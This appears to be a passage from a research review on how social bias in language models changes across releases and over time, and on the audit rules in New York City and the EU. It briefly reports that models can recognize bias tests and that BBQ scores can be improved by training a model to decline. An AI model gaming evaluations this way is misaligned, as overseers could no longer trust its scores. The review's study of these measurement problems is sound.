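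A newer model might also recognize that it is being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models their earlier requests and asked what each was for. The models described 89% of the obvious side-by-side comparisons as tests of fairness or bias, but none of the requests with a single applicant. When they chose from a list of possible purposes, they identified single-applicant requests as fairness tests from 10% of the time for Claude Sonnet 5 to 96% for Gemini. Gao and colleagues also showed applicants one at a time, so recognizing the test could have influenced some of the models they studied. It is unknown how often older models recognized such tests.

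Tests on medical cases offer some support for a change in bias between model generations. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite an earlier study in which GPT-2 and GPT-3 recommended significantly different pain treatment depending on the patient's race and gender. They tested 17 newer models, some in several configurations, on 50 cases from that study and six of their own. None of their 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction, and almost all differences in estimated pain on the older study's cases were smaller than a quarter of a point on a scale from 0 to 10.

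This comparison is closer than most because it uses the same cases, though the prompts and scoring may still differ. The result is weaker for opioid prescriptions, because Young and Matthews couldn't exclude gaps of about 20 percentage points in the first part of their study. Treatment also varied widely between models, which gave a White male patient the high opioid dose in anywhere from 6% to 93% of answers. Replacing one model with another could therefore change a patient's treatment far more than changing the patient's race within one model.

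Some systems from after 2023 still showed the older pattern. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024) examined embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a program can match résumés with job descriptions. The models significantly preferred names associated with White people in 85.1% of comparisons and women's names in only 11.1%. Embedding models rank documents by similarity and don't answer questions, so training a chatbot to answer more carefully wouldn't necessarily fix this bias.

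### Direct questions and simulated decisions

A model can stop stating a stereotype and still act on it. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Li, Shirado and Das, 2025) tested four generations of OpenAI models for both behaviors. To measure explicit bias, the researchers described a decision, such as leaving home before a possible flood, and asked the model which group the person who made it most likely belonged to, with "unknown" as a possible answer.

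To measure implicit bias, they had the model invent 100 people for each group, complete with names and short biographies, and then decide on behalf of each one. They repeated this for four scenarios and three kinds of groups (gender, race and political views), giving twelve cases. The score for a case is

gap = highest share of any group choosing an option − lowest share of any group choosing it

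99 of GPT-4o's 100 Asian characters obeyed a request not to join a protest, while none of its Black or Native American characters did, a gap of 0.99.

| Model | Explicit: cases with a significant gap | Explicit: average gap | Implicit: cases with a significant gap | Implicit: average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 12 of 12 | 0.808 | 2 of 12 | 0.069 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 9 of 12 | 0.741 | 10 of 12 | 0.549 |
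| GPT-4-turbo | 0 of 12 | 0.000 | 9 of 12 | 0.513 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 12 | 0.083 | 11 of 12 | 0.549 |

Explicit bias almost disappeared between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo. GPT-4o's average of 0.083 comes from a single case about political views, in which it gave the same answer 500 times.

Li and colleagues conclude that implicit bias increased as models advanced, but all of the increase occurred between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5-turbo. They explain that most of GPT-3's characters made the same decision whatever their group or circumstances, so GPT-3's low score partly reflects its inability to play different people. The average hardly changed from GPT-3.5-turbo onward, so the results better support the claim that implicit bias persisted than the claim that it increased.

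The test also encourages differences between groups, because its instructions tell the model to describe how likely a person of a given group is to evacuate and then decide for that person. When the researchers left out the biographies, GPT-4o showed no significant gap by gender or race in the flood scenario. GPT-4o's behavior in a simulation is evidence of how it portrays groups, but only weak evidence of how it would judge two real applicants.

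### Prejudice against a dialect

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, found a similar split without asking models to adopt a persona. They gave models tweets in African American English and versions of the same tweets in standard American English, then measured how strongly each model associated adjectives such as "lazy" or "intelligent" with the writer. These prompts never mentioned race. For comparison, the researchers also asked the models about African Americans explicitly.

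One study compared language models' associations with African American English to surveys of Americans' stereotypes of African Americans from 1933, 1951, 1969 and 2012. The stereotypes that the dialect triggered agreed most with the 1933 survey and least with the 2012 one. The stereotypes that the models stated openly about African Americans showed the reverse pattern. GPT-4 most strongly associated African Americans with being passionate, intelligent and ambitious, but speakers of the dialect with being suspicious, aggressive and loud. The dialect also affected the models' decisions in hypothetical trials, where they convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English.

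Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favorability of the adjectives the models openly associated with African Americans rose from −0.22 to 1.05. For adjectives associated with African American English, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, which isn't a significant change. Given the reported spread, the true change for the dialect could be anywhere from about −0.3 to +0.5, so any improvement was much smaller than the 1.27-point rise for open stereotypes.

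Later models still show the prejudice when retested. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small model from OpenAI's GPT-4 series rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets on twelve traits. The models rated African American English more negatively, and the difference grew when they saw both tweets in a pair together. Naming the dialect increased it further, whereas Hofmann and colleagues had found that naming the group produced more favorable answers. The results may differ because one study named a dialect and the other named a group of people.

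Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten models with public weights on adjectives that matter to landlords, neighbors and roommates. All ten associated African American English with more negative adjectives than standard American English, and the associations for Nigerian Pidgin were even more negative. The paper also cites a comparison by Eve Fleisig and colleagues in which GPT-4's replies showed better comprehension of minority dialects than its predecessor's, but 18 percentage points more stereotyping.

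These retests show that dialect prejudice persisted in newer models. They can't show whether it weakened, because each retest uses its own adjectives and scale. Running the 2024 test unchanged on current models with public weights would show whether it did, and the tweets are already available.

### Invented people from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5

In *When LLMs Imagine People*, Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026) followed OpenAI's models for longer. They asked each model to invent diverse user profiles, 20 at a time, until they had 10,000 per model. They then measured how strongly the profiles' names, genders, ethnicities and sexual orientations were associated with their social class, education, occupation and main interest.

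Their measure, Cramér's V, is zero if, for example, every ethnicity has the same mix of occupations, and rises as ethnicity better predicts occupation. They rescaled it so that values above 1 count as very high. The first four columns below average the published scores over social class, education, occupation and interest, and the last column averages all 16 combinations.

| Model | Name | Gender | Ethnicity | Sexual orientation | All |
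|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.02 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.11 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5 | 1.26 | 0.73 | 1.06 | 0.75 | 0.95 |

The overall score fell until GPT-4o and then rose past its starting point. A study that ended in 2024 would have reported steady improvement. Names have the highest scores, perhaps because a model that reuses stock characters repeatedly gives the same name the same job. The other three attributes also rebound, with successive averages of 0.73, 0.62, 0.62, 0.75 and 0.85.

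Model size again accounts for differences almost as large as those between generations. GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in its series, scored 0.71, the same as GPT-4, while GPT-5 mini scored 0.92. A customer who moved from GPT-4 would have seen a large increase in the average with GPT-5 but no change with GPT-5 nano.

Cramér's V measures how strongly the invented characters' traits are associated but not the direction of the association, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean more of the usual stereotypes. In OpenAI's earlier models, about 10% of both gay and heterosexual characters worked in computing. In the GPT-5 series, 22% of gay characters and 17% of heterosexual ones did. Sexual orientation predicted occupation better in the newer models, but the change didn't follow a familiar stereotype. A reader has to look at the profiles to judge what they imply about a group.

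### Answering questions and writing stories

Developers often measure bias with multiple-choice questions. The best-known collection is BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. Its ambiguous questions describe two people from different groups and ask something the text doesn't reveal, such as which of them gave up on a career. The correct answer is "unknown". The bias score is the share of stereotypical answers minus the share that go against the stereotype.

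A model that always answers "unknown" to the BBQ questions whose text doesn't give the answer gets a perfect bias score. A developer can therefore easily improve the score by training a model to decline. Explicit bias may also have fallen this way in the tests by Li and colleagues. BBQ includes a second set of questions whose text does give the answer, so that a model can't do well overall by always declining. Any comparison of two releases has to use the same set of questions and the same formula for both.

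*Social Bias Benchmark for Generation* (Jin, Kang and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers including OpenAI and Google evaluate their models with multiple-choice tests. To see whether the results carry over to longer writing, the researchers turned the BBQ questions into story openings. Each opening mentions two people but calls them only "one" and "the other" when it describes what each did. The model continues the story, and GPT-4 checks whether the continuation gives the stereotypical role to the stereotyped person. The table shows the share of stories that follow the stereotype minus the share that go against it, with the spread over five runs.

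| Model | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.124 ± 0.022 | 0.126 ± 0.018 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.150 ± 0.028 | 0.211 ± 0.024 |
| GPT-4o | 0.161 ± 0.012 | 0.250 ± 0.005 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.157 ± 0.043 | 0.167 ± 0.018 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.103 ± 0.070 | 0.242 ± 0.046 |

Among models from the same developer, the more capable ones tended to do better on the questions and worse on the stories. OpenAI's scores in Korean doubled from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o. The English scores rose much less, and Anthropic's two models don't follow the pattern in English, although the spread for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is very wide. Across all ten models in the study, those with lower bias scores on the questions didn't tend to have lower scores on the stories in either language. An improved BBQ score for a new release is evidence about how the model answers such questions, so a company that uses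 the model for writing needs a different test.

In 2024, Raluca Fulgu and Valerio Capraro found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o often attributed stereotypically masculine sentences to girls but rarely attributed feminine ones to boys. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, repeated the test with the same sentences on ten newer models. The difference was gone in GPT-5.5, which attributed 9% of masculine sentences and 10% of feminine ones to the opposite gender. Another short test of gender bias can still give a different result for the same model.

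In a second test, models rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable it would be to abuse or torture someone to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The older OpenAI models accepted abuse of a man more readily than abuse of a woman, but showed no such difference for torture. GPT-5.5 showed a large difference for both. Its average ratings were 1.0 for abusing a woman and 6.1 for abusing a man, and 1.2 for torturing a woman and 5.4 for torturing a man. An auditor would have reported that OpenAI had removed a gender bias if they had used only the first test, or that the bias had spread if they had used only the second.

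### Post-training as an explanation

Post-training is a plausible cause of many of these changes, because developers use it to teach models how to respond to questions about race and gender. It would explain why open stereotypes faded while associations with a dialect remained. In Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models*, the researchers who audited Texas teaching applications similarly caution that a preference for minority applicants may be an overcorrection in post-training and shouldn't count as a fairness fix.

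Gao and colleagues never tested this explanation. They note that the race and gender gaps are correlated across their models, as one would expect if a single kind of training shifted both. But the correlation, 0.31 across the 13 models with both results, falls to −0.07 when GPT-3.5-turbo is excluded. Among the later models, a stronger preference for Black-coded names is not associated with a stronger preference for women. Claude 3 Haiku has by far the largest gender gap but no clear race gap, and Llama-3.1-8B has the largest race gap but only a modest gender gap.

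The comparison between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 is more direct because only GPT-3.5 was trained with human feedback, but OpenAI may have changed other things at the same time. Human feedback also doesn't reliably produce favorable open stereotypes. *Aligning to What?* (2025) applied the same kind of test to its own set of models and found negative open associations with African Americans in all of them.

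Post-training can also introduce bias. Developers often use a reward model, which scores possible answers, to steer a language model toward answers people would prefer. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which reward models tended to score texts in African American English lower and were on average 4% less accurate on them. One part of post-training could therefore reduce open racism while another reinforces a preference for standard English.

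Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned the same model repeatedly on the same instructions and found that its bias scores could differ greatly between runs. A commercial release usually comes from a single post-training run, so part of the difference between two releases may be due to chance and wouldn't recur if the developer repeated the training.

### Separating the effect of newer text

A model's release date is weak evidence of what text it learned from. A developer can release a new model with the same pretraining and different post-training, or train on text that is a year or more old. When the text does change, the developer may also have filtered it differently or added more text in other languages, so the new text doesn't necessarily reflect a change in how people write.

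To measure how newer training text affects bias scores, a developer would have to compare four versions of a model with the same size and design, one for each combination of older or newer text and older or newer post-training.

| | Old post-training | New post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Old text | +2.0 | −0.3 |
| New text | +1.5 | −0.6 |

The public sees only that the gap went from +2.0 in the old release to −0.6 in the new one, and could just as well attribute the whole 2.6-point change to newer text. In this example, newer text lowers the gap by 0.5 points under the old post-training and by 0.3 under the new one, and post-training accounts for the rest. Each version would also need several training runs, because a difference of 0.3 or 0.5 points could easily be noise.

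Outside researchers can't isolate the effect of newer training text in commercial models, but they can partly do so with models whose weights are public. Some developers publish a base model, which has had only pretraining, alongside the post-trained version. Running the same test on the base models of two successive releases removes post-training from the comparison. The base models could still differ in size, design and data selection, but if they had the same bias score and the post-trained versions didn't, newer text would be an unlikely explanation for the difference.

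## Repeated audits of commercial models over a year

Facchini ran the same investment test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, sending 248,400 requests to models from five providers. On the main test, every model gave more money to founders from elite universities and to women each time, but the size of both effects changed, sometimes even when the model's name stayed the same. Facchini tested most models only once or twice, so it is often hard to tell a lasting change from ordinary variation.

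### The same pitch on three dates

Facchini asked each model to act as an experienced venture capitalist and gave it a short pitch for an AI language-learning app whose founder wanted early investment. The model had to decide whether to invest and, if so, name an amount in euros. Only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. There were 36 names, three women's and three men's for each of six groups: White American, French, Han Chinese, Latino, Kurdish and Roma. There were three elite universities (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and three others (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology). Facchini sent each of the 216 combinations of name and university 25 times, so one run took 5,400 requests.

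The main effect is the extra money for founders from elite universities, which isn't a bias against a protected group and may make economic sense. Facchini chose it because it is large and appears in all the models, so it suits a test of how long an audit result lasts. The gender and origin effects matter more for social bias, but the evidence on origin is weaker. GPT-4o generated the names, Facchini didn't check how people perceive them, and each group has only six names. In 13 of the 16 runs on this pitch, leaving out one name reversed the direction of an origin effect, although the effects that reversed were all 0.10 standard deviations or less.

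### GPT-4.1 after a year

Facchini tested four models in September 2025. A year later, Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and the company hosting DeepSeek's had withdrawn it from the service used for the audit. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under its pinned name, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. The prompts were byte-for-byte identical on the two dates, so a change in their wording can't explain a change in the answers.

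The table shows the effects as Cohen's d, with positive values meaning more money. Origin effects are relative to White American names, and country effects are relative to universities in the United States. The p-values are for the change between the two Septembers and are corrected for testing nine effects.

| Effect | Sep 2025 | Sep 2026 | Oct 2026 | p, by answer | p, by name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
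| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.029 | 0.585 |
| Woman | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.357 | 1.000 |
| French name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 | < 0.001 | 0.131 |
| Han Chinese name | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.07 | 0.094 | 0.790 |
| Kurdish name | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.247 | 1.000 |
| Latino name | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.10 | 0.294 | 1.000 |
| Roma name | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.357 | 1.000 |
| University in China | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 | 0.006 | 0.312 |
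| University in the UK | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 | 0.049 | 0.609 |

The pattern changed, according to a joint test of all nine effects (p = 0.005). Eight effects moved closer to zero, and the advantage for women grew slightly. GPT-4.1 invested in every founder on both dates, so only the amounts could differ. The elite premium fell from about 17,000 to 13,000 euros. The premium for French names, which had been roughly 11,000 euros on an average investment of 121,000, disappeared.

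The nine changes are not independent. The decline in the elite premium comes entirely from the American universities. Harvard's lead over Utah fell from 29,269 to 17,629 euros, while Oxford's lead over Sussex stayed near 17,000 and Tsinghua's over Harbin near 4,700. An audit that compared only Oxford and Sussex would therefore have found almost no difference between the two years. If only Harvard founders had received 11,600 euros less, the overall elite premium would have fallen by 3,900 euros, and the lead of American universities over the others by 5,800 euros, or 0.16 standard deviations. Both figures are close to the observed declines, so the changes in the elite effect and the two country effects may be a single change.

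The origin effects overlap too, because all five use the same six White American names for comparison. The other groups' average advantage over White Americans was 0.18 in 2025 and 0.03 a year later, and it was unchanged in October. This is the most interesting GPT-4.1 result for social bias, because a general tendency to give White American founders less almost disappeared. But slightly larger amounts for those six names would lower all five effects at once. Facchini also didn't test this average, so it isn't an established finding.

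### Thousands of answers but only 36 names

Four of the nine effects changed significantly when each of the 5,400 answers was treated as separate evidence, but none did when analyzed by founder name. Each name appears in 150 answers, which averages out most of the random variation between answers but not any effect particular to the name. If GPT-4.1 favors "Marie Martin" over other French names, all 150 answers share that advantage, and repeating the question would only measure it more precisely. The French effect uses 1,800 answers but compares only six French names with six White American ones.

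Individual names affected the amount independently of gender and origin. Among names of the same gender and origin, the average amount for each name varied with a standard deviation of 4,643 euros in 2025. Random variation between answers alone would produce a standard deviation of only 2,677 euros. Subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of about 3,800 euros for the names themselves.

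The analysis by answer is enough to check whether the model still gives the same results for these 36 names, and it leaves little doubt that the French premium changed. To generalize to founders with French names, an auditor needs the analysis by name, in which the change has a p-value of 0.015 before correction for nine tests and 0.131 after.

The analysis by name had little chance of confirming any individual change. An origin effect had to change by at least 0.34 to 0.47 for the analysis to have an 80% chance of detecting the change after correction, and even the French effect changed by only 0.30. The elite premium had to change by 0.23, more than twice its actual change. The lack of significant results is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4.1 stayed the same. The joint test avoids part of this problem because it tests only whether all nine changes could be zero, so it can combine several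 small changes and needs no correction across effects.

But the joint test compares only one run from each year. It accounts for variation between names, but not for any day-to-day variation in GPT-4.1. The October repeat is somewhat reassuring, because no effect changed significantly or moved by more than about 0.10 in those five weeks. Facchini also finalized the hypotheses after collecting both years' data, so the p-value of 0.005 is weaker evidence than it would be in a test planned in advance.

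The 2025 data also lack a record of which model answered, because Facchini began saving the model name returned with each answer only in 2026. Billing records support the identification of the other three models from 2025, but OpenAI's records no longer go back that far, so the only evidence for GPT-4.1 is the program that sent the requests. Facchini concludes only that the same model name returned different results, and does not say whether OpenAI had replaced the model or changed how it was run.

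### When a successor takes over

Facchini also compared each of the four original models with the model its provider offered in September 2026. In all four pairs, the nine effects taken together differed significantly (p = 0.005 for Google and below 0.001 for the others). The table shows the university and gender effects.

| Original and successor | Elite premium in euros | Elite premium, d | Advantage for women, d |
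|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 → GPT-5.6 Sol | 12,966 → 24,987 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.22 → 0.15 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Gemini 3.7 Flash | 32,141 → 21,051 | 0.42 → 0.41 | 0.22 → 0.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 → DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 31,421 → 75,055 | 0.24 → 0.77 | 0.19 → 0.54 |
| Mistral Large, 2024 → 2025 version | 24,084 → 19,691 | 0.23 → 0.51 | 0.07 → 0.19 |

The raw premium and Cohen's d often change in different ways. OpenAI's premium almost doubled in euros while d fell slightly, and Google's premium fell by a third while d hardly changed. The spread of the amounts had also changed, as it had with Mistral.

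After correction across all 36 comparisons, only DeepSeek's elite premium and its advantage for women changed significantly. The gender result is the clearest change in the treatment of a protected group between an original model and its successor. The earlier DeepSeek model already favored women, as did most recent models in the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues, and the new one favored them much more.

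DeepSeek's elite premium also took a different form. Unlike GPT-4.1, both DeepSeek models turned down many founders, so founders from elite universities could benefit by being funded more often or by receiving more money when funded. The older model funded about 62% of elite founders and 56% of the others, and the elite founders it funded received 30,435 euros more on average than the others it funded. The new model funded about 91% of elite founders and 57% of the others, but the average difference among funded founders was only 9,403 euros.

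To see how much each part contributes, the total gap can be split as follows:

total gap = (difference in funding rate × average amount) + (average funding rate × difference in amount)

For the older model, about 13,500 euros of the gap came from the funding decision and 17,900 from the amounts given to funded founders. For the new model, the figures are about 68,100 and 6,900. An audit of only funded founders would have shown the premium shrinking by two thirds, although the total gap more than doubled.

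In three of the four pairs, the results for the old and new models are also a year apart. Google, DeepSeek and Mistral no longer offered the original models through the services Facchini used, so the comparison used their results from September 2025. If those models had changed during the year, as GPT-4.1 apparently did, the 2025 results would not describe the versions that the successors replaced.

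The measured difference between OpenAI's two models depends on when GPT-4.1 was tested. When Facchini tested both models on the same day, GPT-5.6's elite premium was about 12,000 euros larger than GPT-4.1's. Compared with GPT-4.1's 2025 result, it was only 8,000 euros larger. The same-day difference has a p-value of 0.024 before correction and 0.600 after correction across all 36 comparisons, so even this cleaner comparison doesn't establish a change in the elite premium.

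### Five other pitches

The direction of the two main effects was much more stable than their size. The elite premium and the advantage for women were positive in all 16 runs on the language-learning pitch. But these runs covered only ten models, several more than once, and all used the same names.

To find out whether the pitch was responsible, Facchini tested six models in October 2026 on five more startups: delivery-route software, a bookkeeping tool, an energy monitor for buildings, a physiotherapy app and a marketplace for used children's clothing. Including the original pitch, this gives 36 combinations of model and startup. The elite premium was positive in 35 of them and statistically significant by name in 33. The three without a significant premium all involved GPT-5.6. Women had a clear advantage in every combination except GPT-5.6 on the children's clothing marketplace.

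The size of the elite premium depended heavily on which startup was pitched. The largest premium was 1.6 times the smallest for Claude Fable 5.1 and 2.7 times for Mistral. By comparison, GPT-4.1's premium in 2025 was only 1.3 times its premium a year later. An auditor who used a different pitch on each date could therefore easily mistake the effect of the pitch for a change in the model. Facchini ran the pitches in the same order for every model, so changes during the two days of testing could also explain some of the difference between pitches.

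### Five weeks later

The October run on the original pitch also shows how much scores can change in a short time. Five models were still available under the same name, and Facchini tested them with the same program and settings as in September. The p-values are for the change in the elite premium in euros, analyzed by name.

| Model | Elite premium, d | Advantage for women, d | p | Corrected p |
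|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.37 → 0.38 | 0.22 → 0.18 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Mistral Large | 0.51 → 0.57 | 0.19 → 0.15 | 0.023 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 0.77 → 0.84 | 0.54 → 0.54 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.34 → 0.17 | 0.15 → 0.18 | 0.062 | 0.50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.71 → 0.88 | 0.41 → 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.009 |

GPT-4.1, Mistral and DeepSeek showed no significant change after correction. Claude's elite premium clearly grew, from about 37,000 to 71,000 euros, but Cohen's d rose less because the amounts also became more spread out. The share of Claude's answers offering exactly 420,000 euros rose from 4.7% in September to 28.2% in October. Claude's advantage for women also grew significantly (corrected p = 0.032). This was one of the study's few well-supported changes in a gender effect, and it happened over five weeks rather than a year.

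The cause is unknown. The service returned the same model name on both dates, but something may have changed during the October run, because the first fifth of the requests took 48 minutes and the other four fifths took only 18. Facchini repeated the audit of each model only once, so there is no way to tell whether Claude had changed permanently or regularly varies this much.

GPT-5.6's elite premium halved, but the analysis by name doesn't confirm the change. The premium also varied within the September run, from 0.27 in the first half to 0.42 in the second. That difference is almost as large as the drop over the next five weeks, which Facchini regards as instability rather than drift. GPT-5.6 used only 17 or 18 different amounts in each run, so a slight change in how often it gave each one could shift the score considerably.

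### Changes behind an unchanged name

Researchers had documented such changes before anyone applied the idea to fairness audits. In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou sent the same questions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June. According to Facchini, they found large differences in how the models handled mathematics, code and sensitive questions, and OpenAI never disclosed when or how it had updated the models. But another group compared an early and a late version of GPT-3.5 on 18 biases in managers' decisions, such as overconfidence, and found the answers largely consistent.

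In a more recent example, one measure changed while a related one stayed the same. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked models about moral dilemmas in many forms to measure how much a "yes" or "no" depends on how the question is put. Between June and August 2026, the effect of which answer the prompt listed first roughly halved for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from −0.176 to −0.091 on a scale from −1 to 1. The effect of asking whether the model opposed an action, instead of whether it approved, stayed at −0.273. The model name was the same both times, and reasoning before the answer was switched off.

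The comparison covers only 11 matched groups of questions, but two larger comparisons found similar reductions of 41% to 48%. According to Anthropic's documentation, the weights behind such a model name don't change, though the surrounding systems can. Huang couldn't determine which of these systems caused the change.

To check for ordinary variation, Huang also sent identical prompts to three other models at intervals of a few days to four weeks. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer 97.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 98.8%, but GPT-5.6 Luna only 85.6%. The same number of changed answers could therefore be unusual for one model and normal for another.

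The moral dilemmas don't measure social bias, but hiring audits often ask for a one-word "yes" or "no" too. If a provider's update makes a model more inclined to say "yes", more applicants from every group will get a callback. The gap between groups could then change, because different applicants would be the borderline cases. An auditor might attribute the new gap to a change in how the model treats those groups, when the model had only become more lenient.

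Some changes last only a few days. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations twice a day for 30 days to score decisions by American presidents and proposed reforms. On five days between 15 and 21 September 2026, Claude Opus 5 gave much more neutral scores. At its highest effort setting, it rated 14% of the presidential actions as having no lasting effect on those days, compared with 2.5% on the other days before 22 September. It returned to its usual level on 22 September. Vasilyev found no published change that would explain the episode.

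Mistral's chatbot changed in the middle of the month and didn't change back. Its average confidence in its scores for presidential actions fell from 4.05 to 2.92 on a scale from 1 to 5 when the company moved the account to a new interface. These were consumer chatbots, where users have less control over the model than in Facchini's tests. Still, they show how two audits could mislead an auditor. Someone who tested Opus 5 during its unusual week and again a month later would have recorded a change in the model, although it had only returned to normal.

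Vasilyev also shuffled the order of the questions every day. Scores for presidential actions differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day, most likely because of the new order. Over the following 24 days, the difference grew by another 0.06 to 0.14 points for all the chatbots except Mistral's. A small change in the test can therefore shift scores about as much as several weeks of drift.

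### Political leaning across GPT versions

Research on political bias has gone further in tracking models over time. Political leaning isn't the same as unequal treatment of groups, but studying either over time requires separating changes in the model from changes in the test. *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (Aksoy, Weber and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure that uses dated model names, asks the same questions in several wordings, and tests statistically for bias in each version and for differences between versions. The study applied it to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 and collected 4,000 answers. The newer models leaned less to the left, but still gave progressive answers in personality tests. *ChatGPT is shifting rightwards politically* (Hedrih, 2025) reported a similar shift in an earlier study, though ChatGPT's answers stayed on the libertarian left.

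Researchers can repeat a comparison between versions when the models have dated names, but not when they have an undated name such as "ChatGPT". However, GPT-4.1's results in the investment test changed within a year even though it had a dated name. The approach Aksoy and colleagues propose can show that GPT-5.2 differs from GPT-4o, but if the models were tested at different times, some of the difference could come from changes in how OpenAI served them.

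More frequent measurements help show when a change happened. According to Vasilyev, *Changing Tunes* (Nogueira and colleagues, 2026) put political questions to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI every week for 36 weeks and found a small shift to the right that often coincided with new releases. Vasilyev also describes a 2025 study by Cen and colleagues, who questioned twelve models almost daily during the 2024 American election campaign. They found both gradual drift and sudden jumps, some of which matched known updates while others had no apparent cause. Weekly runs of the investment test could have shown whether GPT-4.1's premium for French names disappeared suddenly or faded over several months.

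## How long laws and providers let an audit stand

Employers in New York City may rely on a bias audit for a year, and the law has no provision for a model that changes in the meantime. The European Union instead requires a new assessment after a substantial change, but its rules for hiring systems don't apply until December 2027. Model providers promise at most six months' notice before they retire a model, and some promise none. Facchini found no public contract that guarantees a stable model.

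### New York City's one-year limit

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates and so replaces or substantially assists human judgment. Since July 2023, an employer may use such a tool for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish the audit results and tell candidates that they use the tool, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains. The auditor can't have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor.

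For each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, the auditor calculates an impact ratio:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the group selected most often

If a tool selects 40% of White applicants, the highest rate of any group, and 30% of Black applicants, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.75. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a poor result can keep using the tool under that law, although the employer may be breaking other laws against discrimination.

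Unlike the applicants in a paired audit, real applicants differ in more than their group, so the ratio can change just because different people applied. The city's rules also call for records of past decisions and allow test data only when there are too few records. They don't limit how old the records can be, so an audit may mostly cover decisions by a model the vendor has already replaced.

Neither the law nor the city's rules mention a new audit after a model change. A lawyer could argue that a screening program with a different language model is a different tool and needs its own audit before use, but the text doesn't settle this. The published summary has to give the dates of the audit and of the employer's first use of the tool. It doesn't have to name the model, so applicants can't tell whether the audited model is still in use.

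The city has done little to enforce even the one-year limit. In December 2025, State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published a review of the responsible city agency's work between July 2023 and June 2025. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), his team examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the agency had found one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized the handling of complaints.

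In a statement reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the Comptroller's office added that the agency had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or didn't post an audit. If the agency struggles to find employers with no audit, it is unlikely to notice when a published audit describes an older model.

### The EU's rule for modified systems

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats most hiring software as high-risk. Before selling a high-risk system, the vendor must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, such as those on risk management, data and human oversight. The data requirements include examining the data for biases that could lead to discrimination. Vendors of hiring software do this assessment themselves, without an outside auditor.

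The vendor has to repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". Under Article 3 of the Act, a change to a system already on the market counts as substantial if it meets two conditions:

1. The vendor didn't foresee or plan the change in the original assessment.
2. The change affects the system's compliance with the requirements, or it alters the purpose for which the vendor assessed the system.

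Suppose a vendor replaces GPT-4.1 with GPT-5.6 in a program that screens résumés. The program's purpose stays the same, so the second condition depends on whether the new model affects compliance. The vendor can hardly know that without testing the model, so it needs at least a partial re-audit to find out whether a full assessment is due. A vendor that had planned for successor models could also argue that the first condition isn't met. For systems that keep learning in use, the Act explicitly exempts changes that the vendor specified and documented in advance.

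Between assessments, Article 72 requires post-market monitoring. The vendor must follow a written plan to collect and analyze data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime and check that it still complies. If the plan includes repeated bias tests, monitoring could catch unannounced changes, but the Act doesn't set how often to run them. Facchini points out that the model provider keeps control of the model and that the Act sets no notice period for changing it.

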